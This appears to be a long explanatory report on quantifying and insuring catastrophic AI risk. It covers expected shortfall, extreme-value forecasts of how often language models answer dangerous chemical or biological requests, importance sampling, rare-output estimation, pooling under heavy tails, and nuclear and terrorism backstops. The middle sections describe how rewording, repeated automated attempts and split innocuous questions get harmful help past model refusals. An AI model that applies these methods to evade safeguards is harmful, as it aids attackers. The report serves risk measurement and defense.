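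This suggests a stricter way to use ES, which is to apply the limit of $2 billion a year to 99% ES instead of average loss. Both activities passed when the limit applied to the average. Activity A still passes, with an ES of $1.09 billion, but B fails because its ES is 50 times the limit. B would fail even if the analyst wrongly put its chance of disaster at 1 in 20,000, because its ES would then be $5 billion. In effect, the regulator requires the average loss to stay under $2 billion even if the analyst has underestimated the chance of disaster a hundredfold.

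The drawback is that the regulator also refuses activities whose chance of catastrophe really is 1 in 20,000, with an average loss of only $50 million a year. The method also doesn't protect against events the analyst left out, because 100 times a probability of zero is still zero. The set of distributions must be limited too, because the highest average loss is infinite if the set includes a Pareto law with an α below 1 and no cap.

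A limit on the average also limits the chance of extreme losses. If losses can't be negative, the chance of losing x or more is at most the average divided by x, whatever the distribution. With an average loss of $1 billion, the chance of losing $1 trillion or more is therefore at most 0.1%, which is exactly the chance for activity B. But to keep the chance of losing $100 billion or more below 1 in 10,000 using the average alone, a regulator would have to set the limit at $10 million a year, which would rule out activity A and most ordinary business.

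Similar bounds help when safeguards may fail together. Srivastava considers two controls, one that fails 10% of the time and another that fails 20% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 2% of the time, but if nobody knows how they are related, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. An attacker who defeats one filter may well defeat a second filter built on the same model, so 10% is the safer figure to use.

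### What has reached AI so far

Some AI policy proposals include limits on the chance of a large loss. Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold specifies a level of damage and the maximum increase in its likelihood, which limits one point on the exceedance curve. Murray and colleagues would give decision-makers the whole curve. R-BED includes ES as an option, but only where there is a defensible loss distribution, which would exclude biological misuse today.

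In machine learning, ES is usually called CVaR and serves a different purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) cites several studies that use it to train agents to avoid their own worst results at a task. This training limits how badly one agent performs, but it doesn't limit how much society loses when somebody misuses a model.

Perrier tries to connect the probability of a catastrophe to a quantity that developers might monitor, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it. In his toy model, this quantity fluctuates at random. There is no loss until it passes a critical value, after which the loss depends on how far past that value it is. Since no large loss can happen without a crossing, the chance of a large loss is at most the chance of a crossing. A developer that kept the chance of a crossing below 1 in 10,000 a year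 would also keep the chance of a large loss below that level.

Perrier makes the stronger claim that for very large losses the two probabilities become practically equal. His proof assumes that the largest losses occur just past the critical value, but in his own worked example the loss grows with the distance past it. If the loss is proportional to the square root of that distance, doubling the loss takes four times the distance, and the chance of a huge loss can be far smaller than the chance of crossing the critical value. The example also produces a heavy tail of losses only if the monitored quantity already has a heavy tail. If the quantity follows a bell curve, large values are extremely rare, and so are very large losses. These objections do not affect the upper limit, but nobody has yet identified the quantity or its critical value for a real AI system.

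### How often a model gives a dangerous answer

Developers can directly measure how often a model answers a request it should refuse, which is a rare event. A laboratory can collect thousands of answers in an hour, which it can't do with attacks. But ordinary tests are still too small to rule out very rare failures. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It takes about 3 million to show that the rate is below 1 in a million, and popular models answer billions of requests a day.

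Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to heavy use. They start from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still succeed once in 100,000 attempts. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. It can show how close a request comes to succeeding even if it never succeeds during the test. The method has four steps:

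1. Estimate p for each of, say, 1,000 test requests.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among 10,000 or 100,000 requests.

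To study misuse, the team had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they took samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence for each substance.

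Jones and colleagues' predictions of the riskiest request were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large proportional error was small in absolute terms.

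The method forecast how often requests would cross a stated level of risk more accurately than the simpler method, with errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude instead of 3 to 4. The team also forecast the chance that at least one of many requests succeeds, which can be high even if each request is very unlikely to succeed. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. The team's forecasts of this chance, made from tests of 1,000 requests, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude.

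### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of request

Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the simulated later requests from the same source. They acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt to the model or forecast beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts from real users that were labeled as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

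They trace such errors to the assumptions that the straight line continues beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be most dangerous. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test then come from a different, milder kind of prompt, and no method of extending the line can correct for that. Analysts have the same difficulty when they estimate the worst attack from records of profit-seeking crime.

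Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it on many simulated tests, penalising the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and block any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the improvement was typically about threefold. The idea is promising for ordinary use, but a determined attacker will look for requests unlike any in the training set.

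In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its single most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the team collected 10,000 replies to each. Wording also made a large difference. The team had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the models being tested, and for one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

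They measure such small chances with importance sampling. They push the model's internal state towards harmful answers, collect replies from this altered version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.02% of the time, each such reply counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

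Angell and colleagues also report good forecasts for unseen requests, but this was a fairly easy test. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of about 300 requests into two sets, so nearly every original request had versions in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

Importance sampling works only if the altered model produces the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has looked for ways to estimate a failure's probability without observing the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the Center's first large test of such methods, estimated the chance that a random input would make a tiny language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular word or word fragment. The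 true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods searched for inputs that produced the word, while others used the pattern of the model's internal activity. Both kinds beat plain random sampling, and the search methods did better overall.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. For the rarest words, the search methods often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. One of the Center's internal-activity methods tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves towards the rare event in stages, much as one could estimate a 1-in-a-billion chance as nine successive 1-in-10 chances. It usually performed best when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tended to overestimate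 could perform best. A regulator worried about catastrophe also has good reason to prefer that method, because a false zero may do far more harm than the delay caused by a false alarm.

Some failures may be too rare for any search to find, which is the case for methods that don't rely on search. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophic output that requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^40. Researchers could calculate this by observing each feature separately, without ever seeing the catastrophe. But the result depends heavily on the features being independent. If a single unusual kind of request activates all 20 together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

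The research is still far from large models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors sometimes below 30% when estimating probabilities 100 times too small for random sampling to measure with the same computing power. These results are for simple, untrained networks with random weights. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, the team moved to such networks after its experiments with language models.

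### From a failure rate to a loss

Even if a developer could use these methods to measure exactly how often its model gives usable help with a catastrophic attack, expected harm would depend on how many people ask, how many of them then carry out an attack, and how much damage each attack does. Suppose people make a million requests a year for such help and 1 in 10,000 succeeds, so the model helps 100 times. If each of those has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a trillion-dollar attack, the chance of such an attack is about 1 in 1,000 a year, as in activity B. The developer has measured only the 1-in-10,000 success rate, and there are almost no data on the 1-in-100,000 chance that help leads to an attack.

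Reducing the failure rate may also reduce harm by less than expected, because attackers can try again. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who automates 50,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. Halving the rate only lowers that chance to 92%. Closing the attacker's account after 100 attempts would lower it to 1%, without any change to the model. Attackers can also share a wording that works, so failures can come in bursts that a rate averaged over all users would not predict.

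Some misuse involves no model failure. An attacker can split a project into questions that each look innocent, and a model that answers them breaks no rule. Srivastava separates misuse from technical failure in R-BED partly because harm can happen when a system works as intended. A model with a failure rate of zero could still add to the expected loss from cyberattacks, since a well-written phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in who sends it.

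## When pooling risk works, when it fails, and who covers the rest

An average loss is easier to accept if somebody can pay in the bad years. Insurers make this possible by pooling risk, combining many exposures so that each bears a share of the total. Pooling works very well for losses like activity A's but badly, or not at all, for losses like activity B's.

### Why a large pool is predictable

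Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to a cyberattack. Its expected loss is $10,000, but the standard deviation is about $100,000, ten times as much. If an insurer covers 10,000 such companies and the attacks are independent, it expects to pay $100 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $10 million, a tenth of the expected payout. The standard deviation per policy shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, so for a pool of a million companies it would be 1% of the expected payout.

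An insurer's premium covers the expected loss, its running costs, and a return for the investors whose capital pays the claims in bad years. The table assumes that the insurer holds enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, that investors want a 10% annual return, and that running costs are $2,000 per policy.

| | 100 policies | 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
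| Total loss in a 1-in-200 year | $4 million | about $127 million |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $3 million | $27 million |
| Return on capital, per policy | $3,000 | $270 |
| Running costs per policy | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium | $15,000 | $12,270 |

Activity B would also cost far more to insure than activity A, although both have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An insurer covering all of A's frauds would need about $80 million of capital beyond the expected loss. If investors want a 10% annual return, that capital would add $8 million a year to a $1 billion premium. To be sure of paying for B's attack, the insurer would need nearly $1 trillion, roughly all the capital that American property and casualty insurers hold, and investors would want about $100 billion a year for it.

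### When a larger pool needs more capital per policy

Insurers would normally handle a risk like B by pooling it with many similar, independent risks. Pooling helps much less when losses are heavy-tailed, and it can make the risk worse.

Suppose that each of n policies produces one independent loss a year from a Pareto law with tail exponent α and smallest loss m. A disastrous total then almost always comes from a single huge loss, so the chance that the total exceeds some very large amount x is about n times the chance that one loss does, or n(m/x)^α. Setting this equal to a small probability q, solving for x and dividing by n gives the extreme Value at Risk per policy:

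VaR per policy ≈ m × q^(−1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

Pooling affects only the last factor. When α is above 1, the formula gives the amount beyond the expected loss, and it holds only for very small q.

| α | VaR per policy in a pool of 100, compared with a single policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | one-tenth |
| 1.5 | about one-fifth |
| 1 | the same |
| 0.8 | about 3 times |
| 0.7 | about 7 times |
| 0.6 | about 22 times |

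To see why, suppose 100 companies share all their losses equally. For a company to bear a given large amount, the pool must suffer a loss 100 times as large, but that loss could come from any of the 100 companies. At α = 2, a loss 100 times as large is 10,000 times less likely for each company, so sharing cuts a company's chance of bearing the large amount to a hundredth of what it would be alone. At α = 0.8, the larger loss is only 40 times less likely, so sharing makes a company two and a half times as likely to bear the large amount.

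Losses this heavy-tailed occur in practice. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that a company facing several such risks does better to hold one than to spread itself over all of them. It also examines six kinds of operational loss at banks, each with an infinite estimated mean, and finds signs that spreading can be harmful even when the tail exponents differ.

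Real losses have an upper bound, so a large enough pool becomes predictable. Ibragimov and Walden (2007) argue in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that an unbounded heavy tail can still be a reasonable approximation when the number of risks is small compared with the largest possible loss. For example, if α is 0.8 and losses range from $1 million to $1 trillion, about one loss in 63,000 reaches the maximum. An insurer would need hundreds of thousands of independent policies before such losses came regularly enough to budget for.

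Policy limits lower the bound. With a limit of $50 million, about one loss in 23 reaches the limit, and a pool of 1,000 policies costs $6.9 billion a year, give or take about 5%. The insurer's losses are predictable because somebody else bears the part of each loss above $50 million.

### Why insurers may refuse to start a pool

*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) shows in a model that insurers may neither offer catastrophe cover nor join a reinsurance market, even when the market is large enough to share the risk fully. The result depends on heavy tails and on limited liability, which means that an insurer's owners can lose no more than the capital they have put in.

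To see how such a trap can arise, suppose each insurer has $10 billion of capital and covers one independent risk, a 1% chance per year of a $100 billion loss. An insurer on its own fails in 1% of years. If five insurers share their losses equally, one catastrophe costs each of them $20 billion, twice its capital, so all five fail together in 4.9% of years. In a pool of 30, each could survive two catastrophes in the same year, and the chance of failure drops to 0.3%. No insurer wants to be among the first to join, because a small pool is riskier than staying out, even though a large pool is safer.

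Limited liability makes operating outside a pool more attractive to an insurer than it should be. After a catastrophe, an insurer on its own pays out $10 billion, and its policyholders go without the other $90 billion. Its owners therefore expect to lose only $100 million a year. In the pool of 30, the insurers would pay nearly every claim in full, and each would expect to lose about $1 billion a year. The pool is viable only if customers pay much higher premiums for this more reliable cover.

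Customers may not do so if cheaper policies look the same. But according to *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), customers who know they would all claim at once may buy less cover as the price falls, and the market can settle into a state where nobody sells cover. A low price should worry these customers because it brings in little money to pay everyone's claims.

Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could coordinate insurers to share the risk. Coordination would help less with frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. A pool of developers would look more like the pool of five than the pool of 30, even if their risks were independent.

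### One cause, many claims

The calculations so far assume that customers' losses are independent. They aren't when a single flaw can affect many customers at once, which is called accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three model providers are behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw at one of them could reach about 27% of an insurer's customers.

The insurer described earlier has 10,000 policies and $27 million of spare capital. Suppose that once in 500 years, on average, a flaw in one provider's model costs each of that provider's customers $1 million. This adds only $540 to the expected loss per policy of $10,000. But when it happens, the insurer owes an extra $2.7 billion, about 20 times what it has available to pay claims in a 1-in-200 year.

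Even a 1% correlation between the losses on every pair of the 10,000 policies would raise the standard deviation of the total tenfold, from about $10 million to about $100 million. Such a small correlation would be hard to detect in individual customers' records. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, group these "micro-correlations" with fat tails and tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together.

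Accumulation has legal as well as technical sources. A single court ruling can expand the liability of thousands of policyholders at once, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that unexpected changes in legal doctrine nearly brought down the American market for general liability insurance in the 1980s. Cloud computing is another source, since three companies supply about 60% of the capacity on which AI agents run. The risk is lower because most application developers keep a backup model from another provider and because frequent updates give a hidden flaw less time to spread.

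These protections were designed for failures of AI in business and do less against misuse. A backup model does not help a hospital when criminals use a newly released model to break into software that the hospital shares with thousands of other firms. This can happen even if the new model has no flaw, because it may be better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses.

### Passing the loss upwards

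Insurers divide large losses into layers. The policyholder pays a deductible, the insurer pays from there up to the policy limit, and exclusions leave some causes of loss uncovered. The insurer buys reinsurance for its own bad years. A typical contract might require a reinsurer to pay the part of the insurer's yearly losses between $100 million and $500 million. Reinsurers pool these contracts across countries, which works for earthquakes because one in Japan does not cause another in Chile. Pooling works less well for software that runs in both countries, because one flaw can cause losses in both at the same time.

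To cover losses beyond what reinsurers will take on, members of an industry can form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) or sell catastrophe bonds to investors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private markets could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars with some strain, but would offer almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion. The state usually pays for losses that large, whether or not it has promised to.

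#### Nuclear accidents

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays after a reactor accident. The operator must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million plus a surcharge. With about 95 reactors, these contributions come to nearly $16 billion. (*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives about $13 billion, which matches the total before an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

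The study describes the government as the next layer, but for commercial reactors the law only caps the operators' liability at the total of the private layers and commits Congress to consider what further compensation is needed. No accident has yet tested this provision. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the first layer, whereas the Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

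#### Terrorism

Before September 2001, most American commercial insurers covered terrorism without charging for it separately. After the attacks, reinsurers withdrew, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards it could get only $150 million of cover, at $6.9 million a year, so each dollar of cover cost about 275 times as much.

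Within about a week of the September 11 attacks, airlines lost most of their cover for injuries and damage to others from war and terrorism, and governments stepped in to keep them flying. Some construction projects stopped because lenders required insurance that nobody would sell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes most of the attacks' economic cost to a "fear factor" among consumers, but argues that insurers made matters worse by withdrawing.

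Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, which made insurers offer terrorism cover again in return for federal support. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, which run to the end of 2027, the support begins once insured losses exceed $200 million from an attack the Treasury has certified as terrorism. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

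Britain had faced the same problem after the IRA bombed the City of London in 1992. Reinsurers withdrew, and in 1993 insurers and the government created Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism risk.

| | Reactor accident, US (Price-Anderson) | Terrorism, US (TRIA) | Terrorism, Britain (Pool Re) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | the operator's insurers, $500 million | each insurer, 20% of its yearly premiums | each insurer, up to an agreed amount |
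| Pays next | all reactor operators, nearly $16 billion | government 80%, insurers 20%, until insured losses reach $100 billion | Pool Re's fund of roughly £7 billion, and its own reinsurers |
| Pays the rest | nobody automatically; Congress decides | nobody automatically; Congress decides | the Treasury, as a loan that Pool Re repays from later premiums |

If activity B's attack counted as terrorism under TRIA, the programme would cover at most a tenth of the $1 trillion loss. It covers only insured losses, and most of the damage from an epidemic could be uninsured.

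The three arrangements also differ in what they charge beforehand. Insurers pay nothing for TRIA before an attack, although the Treasury can recover money later through a surcharge on policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls TRIA a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged insurers to take more risk. The study finds that Price-Anderson has produced a modest net income for the government. There has been no large claim, however, so this shows only that the fees have exceeded the costs so far.

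### What insurers will cover for AI

The AI insurance market is in some ways where the terrorism insurance market was before 2001. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 lay in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, which insurers call silent cover. The study's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in showing that ordinary policies are inadequate. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

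Insurers' behaviour suggests that the concern is genuine, whatever the right figure is. During 2025, several American insurers, including W.R. Berkley, began filing forms that exclude AI from their policies. Standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover took effect in January 2026, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms filed so far. Exclusions protect insurers from losses they have not priced, but leave their customers to bear them. However, Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that existing policies will probably absorb a few large AI losses before AI is insured separately.

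Some specialist insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover losses from AI, such as those caused by a chatbot's false statements or by leaked data. Their limits go up to $50 million, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes as ten to a hundred times too low for the largest companies that use AI.

In a 2026 paper, *Understanding AI risk*, the insurance economist Martin Eling tries to separate the risks insurers can cover from those they can't. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the risks he considers insurable include operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, some liability claims, and cyberattacks carried out with AI. Failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme scenarios with little history are much harder to insure. He recommends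 narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios. Reported AI incidents grew by 30% to 62% a year across four databases, but Eling warns that this partly reflects wider use and better reporting, so actuaries can't treat it as growth in losses.

Eling's division is close to the one between A and B, but misuse complicates it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" criminal misuse. One reason is that insurance can change the behaviour of people who are not party to the contract. For example, a ransomware gang that knows its victim has $5 million of cover can demand $5 million. The insurer can require the victim to take precautions, but it can't impose terms on the gang.

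### Proposals for the largest losses

#### A mutual for developers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that frontier developers insure each other against catastrophes through a non-profit mutual backed by the state. The proposal is modeled on American nuclear power, whose operators set up an institute after Three Mile Island to inspect each other's plants, supported by a mutual that gives discounts to members with good safety records. Developers in a mutual would have a reason to watch each other, since one member's disaster would cost them all.

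Theory offers some support for a separate insurer. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2013), in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Insurers*, find that insurers covering a single type of risk may serve a market best when the risks are few, unequal or correlated. If a general insurer also covered AI catastrophes, one attack could leave it unable to pay house-fire claims. A separate mutual for AI risks would protect the general insurer's customers but still have too few members to make its own losses predictable.

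Trout described parts of the wider arrangement in two 2024 papers. One draws on nuclear law and proposes that developers be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and be required to carry insurance. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. The other proposes that the government cover risks that no private insurer could, and charge each developer a yearly fee based on its estimated risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would provide the estimates, with payments designed to reward honest answers.

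The government would collect the fee while the developer still existed and could change its plans, which is a large advantage over a claim after the event. But setting the fee requires the number that is missing for biological attacks. If experts disagreed about activity B as widely as in the earlier example, the yearly fee could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. Rewarding experts for honest estimates would not narrow that range if they don't know the answer.

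#### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposed selling the risk to investors. A developer would set up a separate legal entity that issues a bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors yearly, and they would get their money back when the bond ends unless a defined catastrophe occurs. In that case, some or all of the money would go towards compensation. Because the money is already set aside, compensation would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

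The cost estimate assumes that investors can expect to lose 2% of their money a year. They would want another four to six times that amount for taking a new and poorly understood risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers paid about $10 million each, the combined $50 million would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.05% of the loss in activity B. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be no more than 0.5% of that loss.

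It is also unclear what should count as a catastrophe. Waiting for a court to assign blame is accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, is quick, but the event may not match the harm. Basing payment on total AI-related losses across the industry avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but weakens each company's reason to be careful.

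The AI Frontiers proposal would charge safer developers less, based on an independent index of their practices. The discount would be small at first. A developer paying $10 million a year at 10% has $100 million of bonds, so moving to 14%, the top of the suggested price range, would add $4 million a year. Leading developers reportedly spend hundreds of millions each year on safety and compliance.

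The proposal treats a lack of buyers as evidence that catastrophe is more likely than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors might also stay away because they cannot judge the risk, or because a payout would probably come just as their technology shares collapsed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more sceptical about how much the price would reveal, because developers know far more than investors do and somebody would still have to pay for a detailed assessment.

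#### Punitive damages for near misses

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a loss it could never pay for. Suppose the developer responsible for activity B has $50 billion. It can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $50 million a year, while the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Other people bear the remaining $950 million.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the study's co-authors, has proposed closing this gap with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If a developer caused a smaller harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for risking that catastrophe. If activity B produced one such near miss every ten years on average, an award of $9.5 billion each time would make up the missing $950 million a year.

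This is a clever way to make a company pay for a disaster while it still can, but it works only if near misses happen often enough, are discovered, and can be traced to the right developer. Failed biological attacks might meet none of these conditions. The court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. If it believed that B's chance was 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would be $475 million. Other scholars want to limit punitive damages for catastrophic harm, because insurers find unpredictable awards hard to cover.

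### Would insurers prevent a loss they don't bear?

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to pay victims, put a price on risk and prevent harm, but a scheme can do one of these without another. For example, a government fund can pay victims even if nobody has priced the risk. Pricing the risk through a bond doesn't necessarily make an attack less likely.

Insurers have prevented some kinds of harm. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims records to work out what was going wrong, and the insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for safer practice. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people credit the programme with much of this. But these losses resembled activity A's in that there were enough of them to study, and an insurer that prevented a death usually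 saved the whole cost of the claim.

The incentive is different when the insurer's own loss is capped. Suppose a safeguard would cut the annual chance of B's attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The table shows how much the safeguard would be worth each year to those who might pay for it.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $500 million |
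| A developers' mutual as large as the nuclear operators' layer | $16 billion | $8 million |
| Buyers of AI catastrophe bonds | $500 million | $250,000 |
| An insurer with one policy at a $50 million limit | $50 million | $25,000 |
| An insurer that excludes AI catastrophes | nothing | nothing |

An insurer with a single $50 million policy would therefore have no financial reason to spend more than $25,000 a year on a safeguard worth $500 million to everyone else. An insurer with 1,000 such policies exposed to the same attack would have reason to spend more, but only to avoid losses up to the point where it went bankrupt. The exclusions of 2025 and 2026 remove even that incentive. The price of a catastrophe bond likewise reflects how often a loss is large enough to wipe out the investors, but hardly reflects how much larger the loss might be, because investors lose the same $500 million whether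 the attack costs $600 million or $1 trillion.

Nuclear power is the best counterexample, since operators' losses were also capped and safety still improved. But the operators had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident could destroy a plant worth billions, much of it uninsured, and they answered to a strict federal regulator. An AI developer does not lose its data centre when a stranger uses its model to attack a power grid. It might lose customers and its reputation, and public anger could also hurt its competitors. That gives a mutual a real incentive to inspect its members, but nobody can say whether the incentive would be strong enough to delay a profitable release.

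Some safeguards would reduce both common and catastrophic losses. An insurer might require a developer to keep records of how people use its model and close suspicious accounts to reduce fraud, and this could also stop a more dangerous attacker. Other safeguards are more specific. An insurer whose liability is capped has reason to pay for a filter that blocks phishing emails, because it prevents frequent losses, but not for one that blocks advice on pathogens. A government could fill this gap by making specific precautions a condition of its support, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests. The insurer could help check that developers comply, but the government would have to decide how much prevention is enough.

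### When the loss is in lives

Insurance moves money from people who have not suffered a loss to people who have. If the payment is large enough, a company can restore its data, replace its machines, and may end up almost as well off as before. When a person dies, the payment goes to someone else, usually the family. After the September 2001 attacks, a federal fund paid victims and their families about $7 billion, an average of roughly $2 million for each death. The money supported widows and children, but a larger fund would not have reduced the number of deaths.

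After an attack that killed a million people, a pool could not even make the payments. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's yearly output. Contributors would also be among the sick and bereaved, and money alone could not quickly produce more nurses or vaccines. A regulator can reasonably tolerate more financial loss when a well-funded pool can pay for it, but the pool does not justify tolerating a higher chance of mass deaths.

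## Limits that become stricter as the death toll rises

Some regulators of chemical plants, dams and other dangerous sites limit the chance of mass deaths directly, and they require large disasters to be much rarer than small ones. They draw the limit as a line on the same graph as an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people against N. An F-N curve is an exceedance curve with deaths in place of dollars. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, so one graph can cover both single deaths and disasters that kill thousands.

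### Farmer's line

In the 1960s, nuclear regulators usually judged a reactor by the worst accident they considered credible, and ignored anything worse. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed considering the whole range of accidents instead. He plotted the frequency of accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and drew a line marking the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release. Over most of the line, a release ten times as large had to be about 30 times as rare. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor meeting Farmer's line would pose to any member of the public, and suggested it would be negligible.

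Later studies plotted deaths instead of releases. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used such curves to compare the risk from a hundred reactors with the risks of air crashes, dam failures and meteorites.

### What the slope means

Most F-N limits have the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^k

where C is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of events that kill at least one person, and k sets how fast the limit falls as the death toll rises. If C is 1 in 100, the limits are as follows.

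| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly frequency at k = 1 | Highest yearly frequency at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

At k = 1, an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and at k = 2 it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a limit with k = 1 risk neutral and one with k = 2 risk averse.

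The term "risk neutral" is slightly misleading, because a limit with k = 1 does not cap expected deaths. If an activity lies exactly on the line, each tenfold band of death tolls adds about 2.3 times C expected deaths, so the total depends on how large the worst event can be. At k = 2, the total cannot exceed about 1.6 times C, however large the worst event is.

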